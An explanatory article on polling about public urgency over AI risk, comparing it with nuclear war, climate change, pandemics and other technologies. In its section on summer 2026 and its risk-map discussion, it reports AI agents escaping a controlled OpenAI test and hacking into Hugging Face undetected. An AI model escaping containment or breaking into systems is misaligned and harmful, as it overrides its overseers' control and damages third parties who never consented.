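# Public urgency about AI risk, and why it lags concern about other dangers and technologies

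## What urgency about a risk is and how surveys measure it

Public urgency about AI risk is the extent to which the public thinks the dangers of artificial intelligence call for action now. It is narrower than worry, because a person can worry about something for years and still think it can wait. Nearly all the evidence comes from opinion polls, most of them American or British. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, with about 1,800 questions on AI in total.

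Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys on AI and found more negative than positive answers in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

People can sincerely say they are very concerned about AI and still not name it among the country's most important problems, because these are different questions. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. About three weeks later another pollster asked adults for the most important problems facing the country, and 63% put prices among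 their top three. *Poll* (KJZZ, 2026) lists the other leading answers as jobs and the economy, health care, elections and democracy, and immigration, but not AI. AI has also trailed nuclear weapons and climate change when pollsters ask about threats to humanity.

### Four things that polls measure

Worry is a state of mind, so the simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much they worry. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked US adults how much, in their daily lives, they worried about the negative effects of AI on their own lives and on society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. The polling company YouGov had recently asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46% had answered "very" or "somewhat". Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" is ambiguous here. Respondents may have in mind how probable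 the outcome is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious the thought makes them. The Quinnipiac question of 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Roser takes its 73% as the share of Americans who believe that AI poses some risk to human survival. The wording supports little more than that, since it doesn't establish how large they think the risk is or whether it troubles them on an ordinary day.

People can think a risk has a substantial chance of happening without worrying much about it. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked a new sample for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the most common was only about 1%, while a minority who gave very high numbers pulled the mean up to 26%. In the same sample, 68% said they worried about AI at most "only a little bit". If half of adults put the chance of extinction at 15% or more, at least 18%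 must have done so while worrying that little. Perhaps their beliefs about the risk do not translate into worry, or perhaps their estimates are imprecise. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who write down a probability may not firmly grasp what it implies. Two months earlier, when its survey used words instead of numbers, only 22% called extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 50 years.

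Priority is the weight people give AI relative to other issues. Surveys usually measure it by making people choose. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, described a typical survey from October 2026 in which 2,527 registered voters each picked three issues from a list of 21. Inflation came first, with 46%. With only three picks, a voter who thinks AI is dangerous may still leave it out. Other surveys ask people to rate each issue separately. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), 50% of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, against 74% for gas and energy prices. Because people can be very concerned about any number of issues, half the country can be "very concerned" about AI while hardly anyone puts it first. The forced choice measures what political scientists call salience, which is how readily an issue comes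 to mind and how much weight it gets against other issues. Saad (2026), writing for the polling company Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

People can show willingness to act by supporting something that others will do or by accepting a sacrifice themselves. Surveys of the first kind find broad support for action on AI. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 86% were in favour. Given four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that the public would rather slow development than stop it. Of all the questions so far, these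 come nearest to measuring urgency, because they concern what should happen now and mention a downside, though it is not obvious that respondents would bear it themselves.

Polls provide much less evidence about actions that demand more of people, such as voting, donating or spending an afternoon at a protest. In *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter limits on AI. A voter can sincerely hold that preference and still choose a candidate based on petrol prices. Dreksler and colleagues warn against inferring behaviour from attitudes, a common temptation because few survey questions ask about behaviour. In the 189 public surveys they analysed, 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe, 7% about behaviour and 4% about feelings.

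### How the form of a question changes the answer

A prompted question lists the possible answers, while an unprompted one asks respondents to supply their own. The results can differ greatly. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 presented Americans with a series of possible consequences of AI, and 65% rated the elimination of many jobs a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Pew had earlier asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Only 9% of that group mentioned job loss, as Rob Wiblin noted when he interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The two polls differ in date and in who answered, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of prompting. Still, it is far easier to agree that a listed danger is serious than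 to think of it unaided.

A prompted list also can't measure a fear that it leaves out. Each year Chapman University in California asks Americans how much they fear each item on a long list. Two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). But the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports in *Czego boją się Amerykanie bardziej niż AI?* that 2026 was also the first year the researchers included questions about AI. The result is therefore good evidence that the fear is now widespread, but it doesn't show how fast the fear grew.

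Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, out of politeness or to get through the questionnaire. It matters most when respondents are shown a single claim and asked whether they agree. A one-sided account of a proposal can have a similar effect. YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause on some kinds of AI research in 2023. Rethink Priorities then told its own respondents that some technology leaders favoured a pause and others did not, and 51% supported one. Opposition rose only a little, to 25%. Because a majority still supported a pause under the more neutral wording, there is reason to trust the finding of majority support more than the exact percentage.

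Middle answers and "not sure" options give people without a settled view an answer to choose. When Pew asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 43% of adults said harm, 24% said benefit, and a third were not sure. Among those who chose harm or benefit, 64% said harm. Yam compared the unsure to undecided voters, whose answers may change with the news. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example of how omitting the middle answer can mislead. In an Office for National Statistics survey, 43% of adults said AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks, and 14% saw more benefits. Without the 43%, it would look as if pessimists simply outnumbered optimists two to one.

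Polls are also subject to sampling error, the chance difference between the people surveyed and the population they represent. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is widest when *p* is one half. The poll that KJZZ reported had a sample of 2,028, which gives a margin of 2.2 percentage points either way. The Chapman survey had just over 1,200 respondents, which gives about 2.8 points. Its published margin is 3.79, most likely because weighting a sample to match the population reduces precision. In that survey, 51.9% feared that AI would harm the political process, 51.8% feared serious illness in someone they love, and 49.7% feared that AI would hurt the economy. The first of these fears ranks third and the last seventh, but the order of places three to ten could easily be due to chance.

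The margin of error doesn't account for a sample that was skewed from the start. Roser left out every poll that relied on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and gave an example of how misleading they can be. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Only 18% of the AI surveys for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling data used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The Rethink Priorities polls of 2023 also relied on an opt-in panel, although the researchers used a statistical model to adjust the answers to the makeup of the US population.

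### Which danger people have in mind

"AI risk" can mean at least four things to someone answering a poll. The most familiar is job loss. Another is deception and misuse, which covers fraud, faked images, hacking and AI-assisted attacks. A third is loss of human control, the danger that AI systems will act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. The fourth is extinction, which could follow from either misuse or loss of control. Extinction is the extreme case of existential risk, a term that also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

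People rate some of these dangers much higher than others. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The poll also asked about slower harms that fall outside the four headings. 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. Pew's respondents, who answered in their own words, put more emphasis on such slower harms. The largest group, 27%, wrote about the erosion of human abilities and relationships, which also hardly fits any of the four headings. Wiblin remarked that few people in the AI industry would have put it at the top. Another 18% mentioned inaccurate information, 17% loss of control and 11% misuse.

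It also matters whether a survey asks about harm to the respondent or to society as a whole. Three in ten workers or fewer may fear for their own jobs while a majority fears for jobs in general. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

All this makes answers about "AI risks" in general hard to interpret. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Some of that gap may come from the parties having different harms in mind. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of inequality, but only 16 points more likely to see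 a high risk of extinction. The way a survey describes AI can also shift the answer. Monmouth University, which described AI as computers that can think for themselves, found in early 2023 that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from it. Rethink Priorities found 48% a few months later, but it also offered more answer options, so the description is only one possible reason for the difference.

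### The CAIS statement

The best-known attempt to put AI among the gravest dangers is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The organisers wrote in a preamble that they hoped to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

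Within days, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults whether they agreed with the sentence. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. These figures from June 2023 are out of date, but they still show how little can be concluded from this kind of agreement.

The statement contains no date and no policy. Because "a global priority" can be one of many, respondents could agree without ranking AI above inflation or health care. The familiar dangers in the second half of the sentence may have persuaded some people to agree, and agreement bias also raises the figure. Rethink Priorities randomised whether the favourable or the unfavourable answers came first, and asked separately whether people supported the statement, with nearly the same result (58% for, 22% against). This guards against an effect of answer order, but not against people agreeing because the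 sentence sounds reasonable and has eminent signatories. In the same sample, 68% hardly worried about AI at all.

Agreement also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects results for the same sentence from several groups. In July 2023, 70% of a national sample of US voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares polled people who had come to hear Soares argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and found that 93% agreed before the talk and 96% after it. Two of the three groups were far from typical, and the years differ, so the numbers do not form a trend.

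Agreement with the CAIS statement may also be a poor measure of how much people want action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public about extinction will not build a movement that demands action. If that is right, a large majority could agree with the statement for years without creating much political pressure. People who reject the statement may still want safety rules for AI companies this year. Rethink Priorities noted that people may support concrete measures against AI risk without accepting that it belongs with pandemics and nuclear war, and some who rejected the statement thought the danger lay in the future or that other threats were more pressing.

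## How AI ranks against nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

When pollsters asked between 2023 and 2025 what could wipe out humanity, far more people named nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic than AI. This result held across surveys that worded the question differently. Worry about AI is widespread in 2026, but most of the new polls ask only about AI, so it is harder to tell whether people now worry about it as much as the older dangers.

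### Rankings of extinction threats from 2023 to 2025

The most detailed unprompted ranking comes from Britain. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand and weighted the results to match the adult population. They estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9% would name AI, about the same as natural disasters (10%).

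Which danger ranks first depends on how the researchers group the answers. They counted war in general separately from nuclear war. When they combined the two, 75% of respondents had mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction, compared with 65% who had mentioned climate change or another environmental problem. AI is far behind with either grouping. The answers don't show how likely people thought any of these outcomes were, so a respondent who listed AI may have considered it barely possible.

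Open questions in other countries have given similar results. Rethink Priorities cites two smaller surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks. When asked for their top three possible causes of extinction by 2100, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI.

More people name AI as a threat when a survey lists it as an option. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a British survey in which people could choose up to three causes of extinction from a list. In that survey, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change, 29% pandemics and 17% "robots/artificial intelligence". AI's share had been 5% when YouGov asked the same question in 2016 and was only 7% in February 2022. Over the next 15 months, AI was the only option whose share rose.

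Almost twice as many people picked AI from YouGov's list as named it unaided in Rethink Priorities' survey. Rethink Priorities tentatively suggests two explanations. Extinction from AI may not occur to most people, though some find it plausible once they see it listed. Or people may have thought of it but worry that writing it down would look silly, and seeing it listed reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The open question correctly shows that few people have AI on their minds if the first explanation is right, but underestimates how many do if the second is.

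The surveys are hard to compare because respondents gave different numbers of answers. About nine in ten of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave exactly three, whereas the sum of YouGov's percentages suggests that most people picked two. Fewer picks mean lower percentages, which may be why climate change got only 38% from YouGov, but AI still got a higher percentage there than from Rethink Priorities. If all of Rethink Priorities' respondents had given three answers and all of YouGov's had given two, AI would have had 9 of every 300 answers without a list (3%) and 17 of every 200 with one (8.5%), nearly a threefold difference. The list may therefore have increased AI's share of answers more than the raw percentages suggest. This calculation is rough because people who stop at two picks probably leave out the dangers they find least likely. YouGov's survey also came soon after the CAIS statement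 had put extinction from AI in the headlines, while Rethink Priorities' came more than a year later.

When people can rate each danger separately, AI comes much closer to the others. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about nine possible causes of extinction, one at a time. Two thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war. Fewer were concerned about pandemics (53%), climate change (52%) and AI (46%), which ranked fifth. AI was six points behind climate change, compared with 21 points on the British list, where people had to choose among the dangers.

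Separate ratings have a weakness too, because mentioning a particular cause, whether AI or an asteroid, seems to raise the concern that people report. Earlier in the same survey, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Slightly more were concerned about AI ending it, even though extinction by AI is only one way for humanity to end. YouGov took this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

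YouGov showed Americans its list twice in 2025, and the order barely changed. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from August, AI was fifth with 16%. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), from late September, it was seventh with 12%, behind a volcano or tsunami and a religious apocalypse. Chance could account for most or all of that drop. In September, YouGov also asked about the Bible and the end of the world before showing the list, which may have made some respondents think of religious endings.

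| Survey | Form of the question | Nuclear war or weapons | Climate change | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2023 | Rate each threat separately (share at least somewhat concerned) | 66% | 52% | 53% | 46% |
| Britain, 2023 | Choose up to three from a list | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| Britain, July–August 2024 | Write down three | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% |
| United States, August 2025 | Choose up to three from a list | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% |
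| United States, September 2025 | Choose up to three from a list | 51% | 35% | 26% | 12% |

AI's rank also depends on what people think of the other dangers. In the August survey, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. Republicans ranked AI above climate change mainly because so few of them picked climate change. Rethink Priorities noticed something similar in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised it. The researchers had no firm explanation, but suggested that these voters were much less likely to name climate change and so were freer to give a less obvious answer.

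### Worry about AI in 2026

The newest ranking that includes both AI and older dangers is the Chapman University survey of American fears from spring 2026, and AI ranked much higher there. According to Marketplace, the fear that AI will harm the political process came just behind the fear of another world war. Both that fear and the fear that AI will hurt the economy ranked above climate change, cyberterrorism and not having enough money for the future. The fear that AI will replace people at work ranked just below climate change.

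The Chapman survey is consistent with the extinction rankings because it measures what people fear, rather than what they think is likely to cause extinction. Its top fear, year after year, is corrupt government officials, which few people would consider an extinction risk. A person can easily fear AI's effect on elections more than a warmer climate and still think climate change is more likely to cause extinction. AI also appears on the list as at least five separate fears, which gives it several chances to rank high. Still, the survey is good evidence that AI no longer ranks below every older danger when people are asked what frightens them.

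Other polls from the first half of 2026 also found widespread unease. In March the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 80% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35% were very or somewhat excited about it. In Britain, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

By autumn, pollsters were asking more about the speed of AI development and large-scale harm. In mid-September, a CBS News/YouGov poll found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more Americans worried about people using the models to harm others. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. It also found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to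 prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

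Several polls asked directly about the end of humanity, and the share of people who saw a risk depended on how large a risk the question specified. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction. A Politico poll in September let people choose among more levels of risk. About two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, from the Russian news site 72news.ru, reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very small one and 7% none. The site relays a news agency's account, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the top two answers add up to 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll.

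In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had already found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Yet nuclear war and climate change ranked far above AI on YouGov's British list that year.

### The incidents of summer 2026 and whether they changed opinion

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. At first neither company knew. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that summer, giving the public a rare concrete case of AI systems doing serious damage that nobody had asked for.

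Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. Many commentators saw his post as a blunder or a marketing ploy. Axios pointed out that leading figures had voiced similar views for years, including Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that there is no scientific way to calculate such odds, and that people who quote them don't always mean literal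 extinction. Soon afterwards, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and 69% of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news.

The poll shows only a small change in opinion. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had a similar one, the margin for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so a 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) gives an earlier reading of 35% negative and 10% positive, with a majority in between. By September the positive share was 11%. Opinion may slowly be becoming more negative, but the changes in these polls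 are too small to establish that.

Polls also moved by similar amounts before the incidents, and not always in the same direction. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years fell from 42% in February and March to 39% in June and July. This 3-point fall is as large as the later rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and just as likely to be noise.

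The share of people who think AI is moving too fast doesn't show a jump either. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 60% of registered voters in January thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of adults thought AI was advancing too fast in early May. The AP-NORC figure of 64% in October falls between the two. The three polls used different wordings and samples, so the drop from 71% to 64% doesn't mean people grew calmer. But a clear majority already thought AI was moving too fast before the agents broke out.

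A larger and better documented change took place over the previous year. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Both changes are too large to be explained by sampling error, and both came before the summer. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, also found that attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

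The incidents may still have had an effect. The August Reuters/Ipsos poll may already have reflected news of the break-in, in which case the later rise would understate the full effect. But even a real rise in September would be hard to attribute to one cause, because the resignation, the warnings, the calls for a slowdown and local protests against data centres all came within a few months, during an election campaign.

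A general question about AI's impact on society may also miss a change in how people rank the gravest dangers. In January 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. When YouGov repeated the question after Russia invaded Ukraine, that share had risen to 61%, while the share choosing climate change had barely changed. An event that makes a danger vivid can evidently raise the share of people who choose it by 18 points in a short time. The best test of whether the summer of 2026 did the same for AI would be to ask the question again and compare the result with the 12% and 16% of 2025.

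### Where AI still lags

AI lags furthest behind when people have to say what matters most, but there it lags behind everyday problems, not other global dangers. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans the open question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, got 1% in both August and September 2026. Government got 26% and inflation 17%. The environment and climate change together also got 1%, and diseases got less than half a percent. The words "this country today" steer people towards problems at home.

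Even voters who think AI could end humanity rarely rank it among their top issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% of voters did both, so most of the 6% who picked AI didn't consider extinction likely and presumably chose it for some other reason, such as jobs. The article's title is too harsh, though, because voters could pick only two issues.

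In September 2025, AI was still well behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics in perceived likelihood. The 2026 polls show that many people think extinction from AI is a real possibility, but they did not include the same question about nuclear war, so a figure such as 33% can't be used to rank AI. AI may have moved up since 2025, but its share would have to have roughly tripled to reach that of climate change on YouGov's list.

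Worry about AI no longer consistently lags behind worry about other dangers. In the Chapman survey, two fears about AI ranked above climate change and below world war. But the survey's leading AI items concern politics and the economy, so it doesn't replace the April 2023 comparison of worries about extinction. In that comparison, AI ranked behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

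Willingness to act is the hardest to compare. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 whether the government should draw up realistic contingency plans for various threats, 64% wanted plans for AI, up 37 points from 2016. About as many wanted plans for meteorites, but 88% wanted them for nuclear threats, 87% for pandemics and 82% for climate change. American polls from 2026 find strong support for action on AI but don't compare it with anything else. In May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). This is among the most direct measures of urgency in these polls, and it shows that most voters think AI calls for action now. However, respondents could call AI regulation urgent without ranking it against other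 problems.

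## How reactions to AI differ from reactions to nuclear power, gene editing and GM food

Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics offer people nothing they want, whereas AI is a product that many people use and like. Nuclear power, gene editing and genetically modified (GM) food are closer comparisons because each raised hopes as well as fears. Concern about AI is lower than concern about some technologies and higher than concern about others. Around 2020, more people worldwide expected harm from GM food than from AI, but AI is now among the less welcome technologies in European Union polls.

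### How the psychometric method works

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much technological risk people accept by looking at the risks they already tolerated. He assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. From historical figures he concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Doubts about Starr's assumptions led psychologists to ask people about risk directly, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*.

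In their approach, the psychometric method, people first rate how risky many different hazards are, how risky each should be and how strictly the government should regulate it. In the first such study, from 1978, people also rated 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists. Five of the scales were whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it has an effect, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and how much control people have over it. The other four were how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people dread it, and how severe the consequences are.

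The researchers then average the ratings, so that each hazard has one score per scale. Many of the scales overlap. Hazards that people rate as voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well known, and hazards that appear to threaten future generations also tend to seem catastrophic. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that replaces such overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions. With two dimensions, a hazard's standardised score on scale *k* is

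*z*ₖ = *a*ₖ*D* + *b*ₖ*U* + *e*ₖ

where *D* and *U* are the hazard's positions on the two dimensions, *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ measure how strongly the scale reflects each of them, and *e*ₖ is the part of the score that neither explains. *D* is dread risk, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. *U* is unknown risk, which is high for hazards that seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Several studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

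With these two numbers, researchers can plot each hazard as a point on a map. Its position predicts laypeople's opinions quite well, and dread matters most. The more people dread a hazard, the riskier they judge it and the more they want its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Experts' judgements depend much less on a hazard's position and mostly track expected annual deaths. Laypeople can estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but they consider more than deaths when they judge how risky something is.

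The map shows average opinion, so it may not describe how any one person thinks. It also depends on the scales researchers choose. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked how similar pairs of hazards were, people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although homicide scores very differently from both on the usual scales. Even with the usual scales, the same two dimensions don't always appear. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analyses American opinion on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate dimension. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that the whole approach ignores the social processes that determine which risks a society fears.

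### Nuclear power and DNA technology on the map

In the 1978 study, people rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale for every undesirable characteristic. They saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people dreaded them less and considered them more voluntary and familiar. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th.

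Later studies added genetic engineering, then called DNA technology. It ranked near the top of the map for unknown risk but only moderately high for dread. People thus saw it as new and poorly understood, but feared it less than a reactor accident. Johnson and Tversky speculated that the similarity between nuclear power and nuclear war fuelled much of the debate about reactors. Genetic engineering had no obvious counterpart to nuclear war.

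In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no immediate deaths, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, yet it greatly affected the entire nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat accidents as information about future trouble. An accident with a technology people think they understand, such as a train, does little to change their expectations, but one with a poorly understood technology can make them expect worse.

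AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which by this reasoning should have alarmed the public, but the results of the Reuters/Ipsos polls barely changed between August and September, possibly because people thought of the break-in as ordinary hacking, a danger they already knew. The lesson people take from an incident apparently depends on what they compare it to. After someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, for example, people seemed to fear other over-the-counter medicines but not foods, although foods are also easy to tamper with.

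### Where AI would fall on the map

The 1978 study did not include AI, and AI's position would depend on what kind people had in mind. The table compares nuclear power with a chatbot and with an autonomous system, which carries out long tasks without supervision. The entries for nuclear power come from the 1978 ratings, but those for AI are estimates based on how such systems work.

| Scale | Nuclear power | Chatbot | Autonomous system |
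|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | No | Mostly | Not for the people it affects |
| Familiar | No | Yes | Not to most people |
| Controllable | No | Mostly, by the user | Doubtful |
| Catastrophic | Yes | Rarely, since harm usually affects one person at a time | Possibly |
| Delayed | Yes | For some harms | Possibly, since damage can go unnoticed |

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to use it, can check the answer and can close the window, and a bad recipe ruins only one dinner. People have less choice when an employer insists on the software, and some harms are slow, such as the erosion of human abilities that many of Pew's respondents described. Scientists also understand AI less well than its familiarity suggests. Public Health Post's *Science, Fast and Slow* (2024) contrasts AI with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places. Scientists know how CRISPR works, though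 not all its consequences, but nobody can explain exactly why a chatbot gives slightly different answers to the same question. A chatbot would probably score low on dread and fairly high on unknown risk, roughly where microwave ovens were on the later, larger map that also included DNA technology.

An autonomous system would probably be much closer to nuclear power than a chatbot would be. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Many copies of a program can also run at once, so a single fault could do damage in many places. If this is right, people who picture an autonomous system should want much stricter rules than people who picture a chatbot. Polls about "AI" rarely establish which kind of system respondents have in mind, and people also disagree about whether AI can act for itself at all.

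Harm may feel less urgent when it is delayed, even though the delay adds to unknown risk. A University of Zurich study found that most people are more concerned about immediate risks, such as losing their jobs, than about a theoretical future threat to humanity from AI.

### How everyday use can lower dread

Everyday use makes a technology familiar, and familiar risks frighten people less. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* attributes the widespread fear of new technologies to uncertainty, which it describes as not having enough answers. Everyday use may supply some of those answers, at least about the product itself, and it also gives people a benefit to weigh against the risk.

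Using AI and knowing about it seem to affect people's views differently. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites research in which people who had used ChatGPT tended to recognise its benefits, while those who knew more about it saw greater risks. People who already like AI are also more likely to try it, so these findings don't prove that using it reassures people.

Familiarity with AI has also not made Americans calmer overall. Chatbots became more common in the year to March 2026, but the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives grew. This may be because using an AI product reduces only the fear of that product, since writing emails with a chatbot, for example, teaches people little about AI weapons.

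### Likelihood, risk and benefit

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) adapted the psychometric method to compare 71 possible developments in AI. Each of 1,100 German adults rated a random 15 developments on how likely they were within ten years, how risky, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. About 230 people rated each development. The scale runs from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

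People saw little risk in AI as a conversation partner in elderly care, which scored −6. They rated criminal misuse (+68), surveillance of private life (+67) and AI determining warfare (+66) among the riskiest developments. The scores for the conversation partner and warfare fit the expectation that people see more risk in autonomous systems than in chatbots. But criminal misuse has a human culprit, so autonomy is not the only thing that frightens people.

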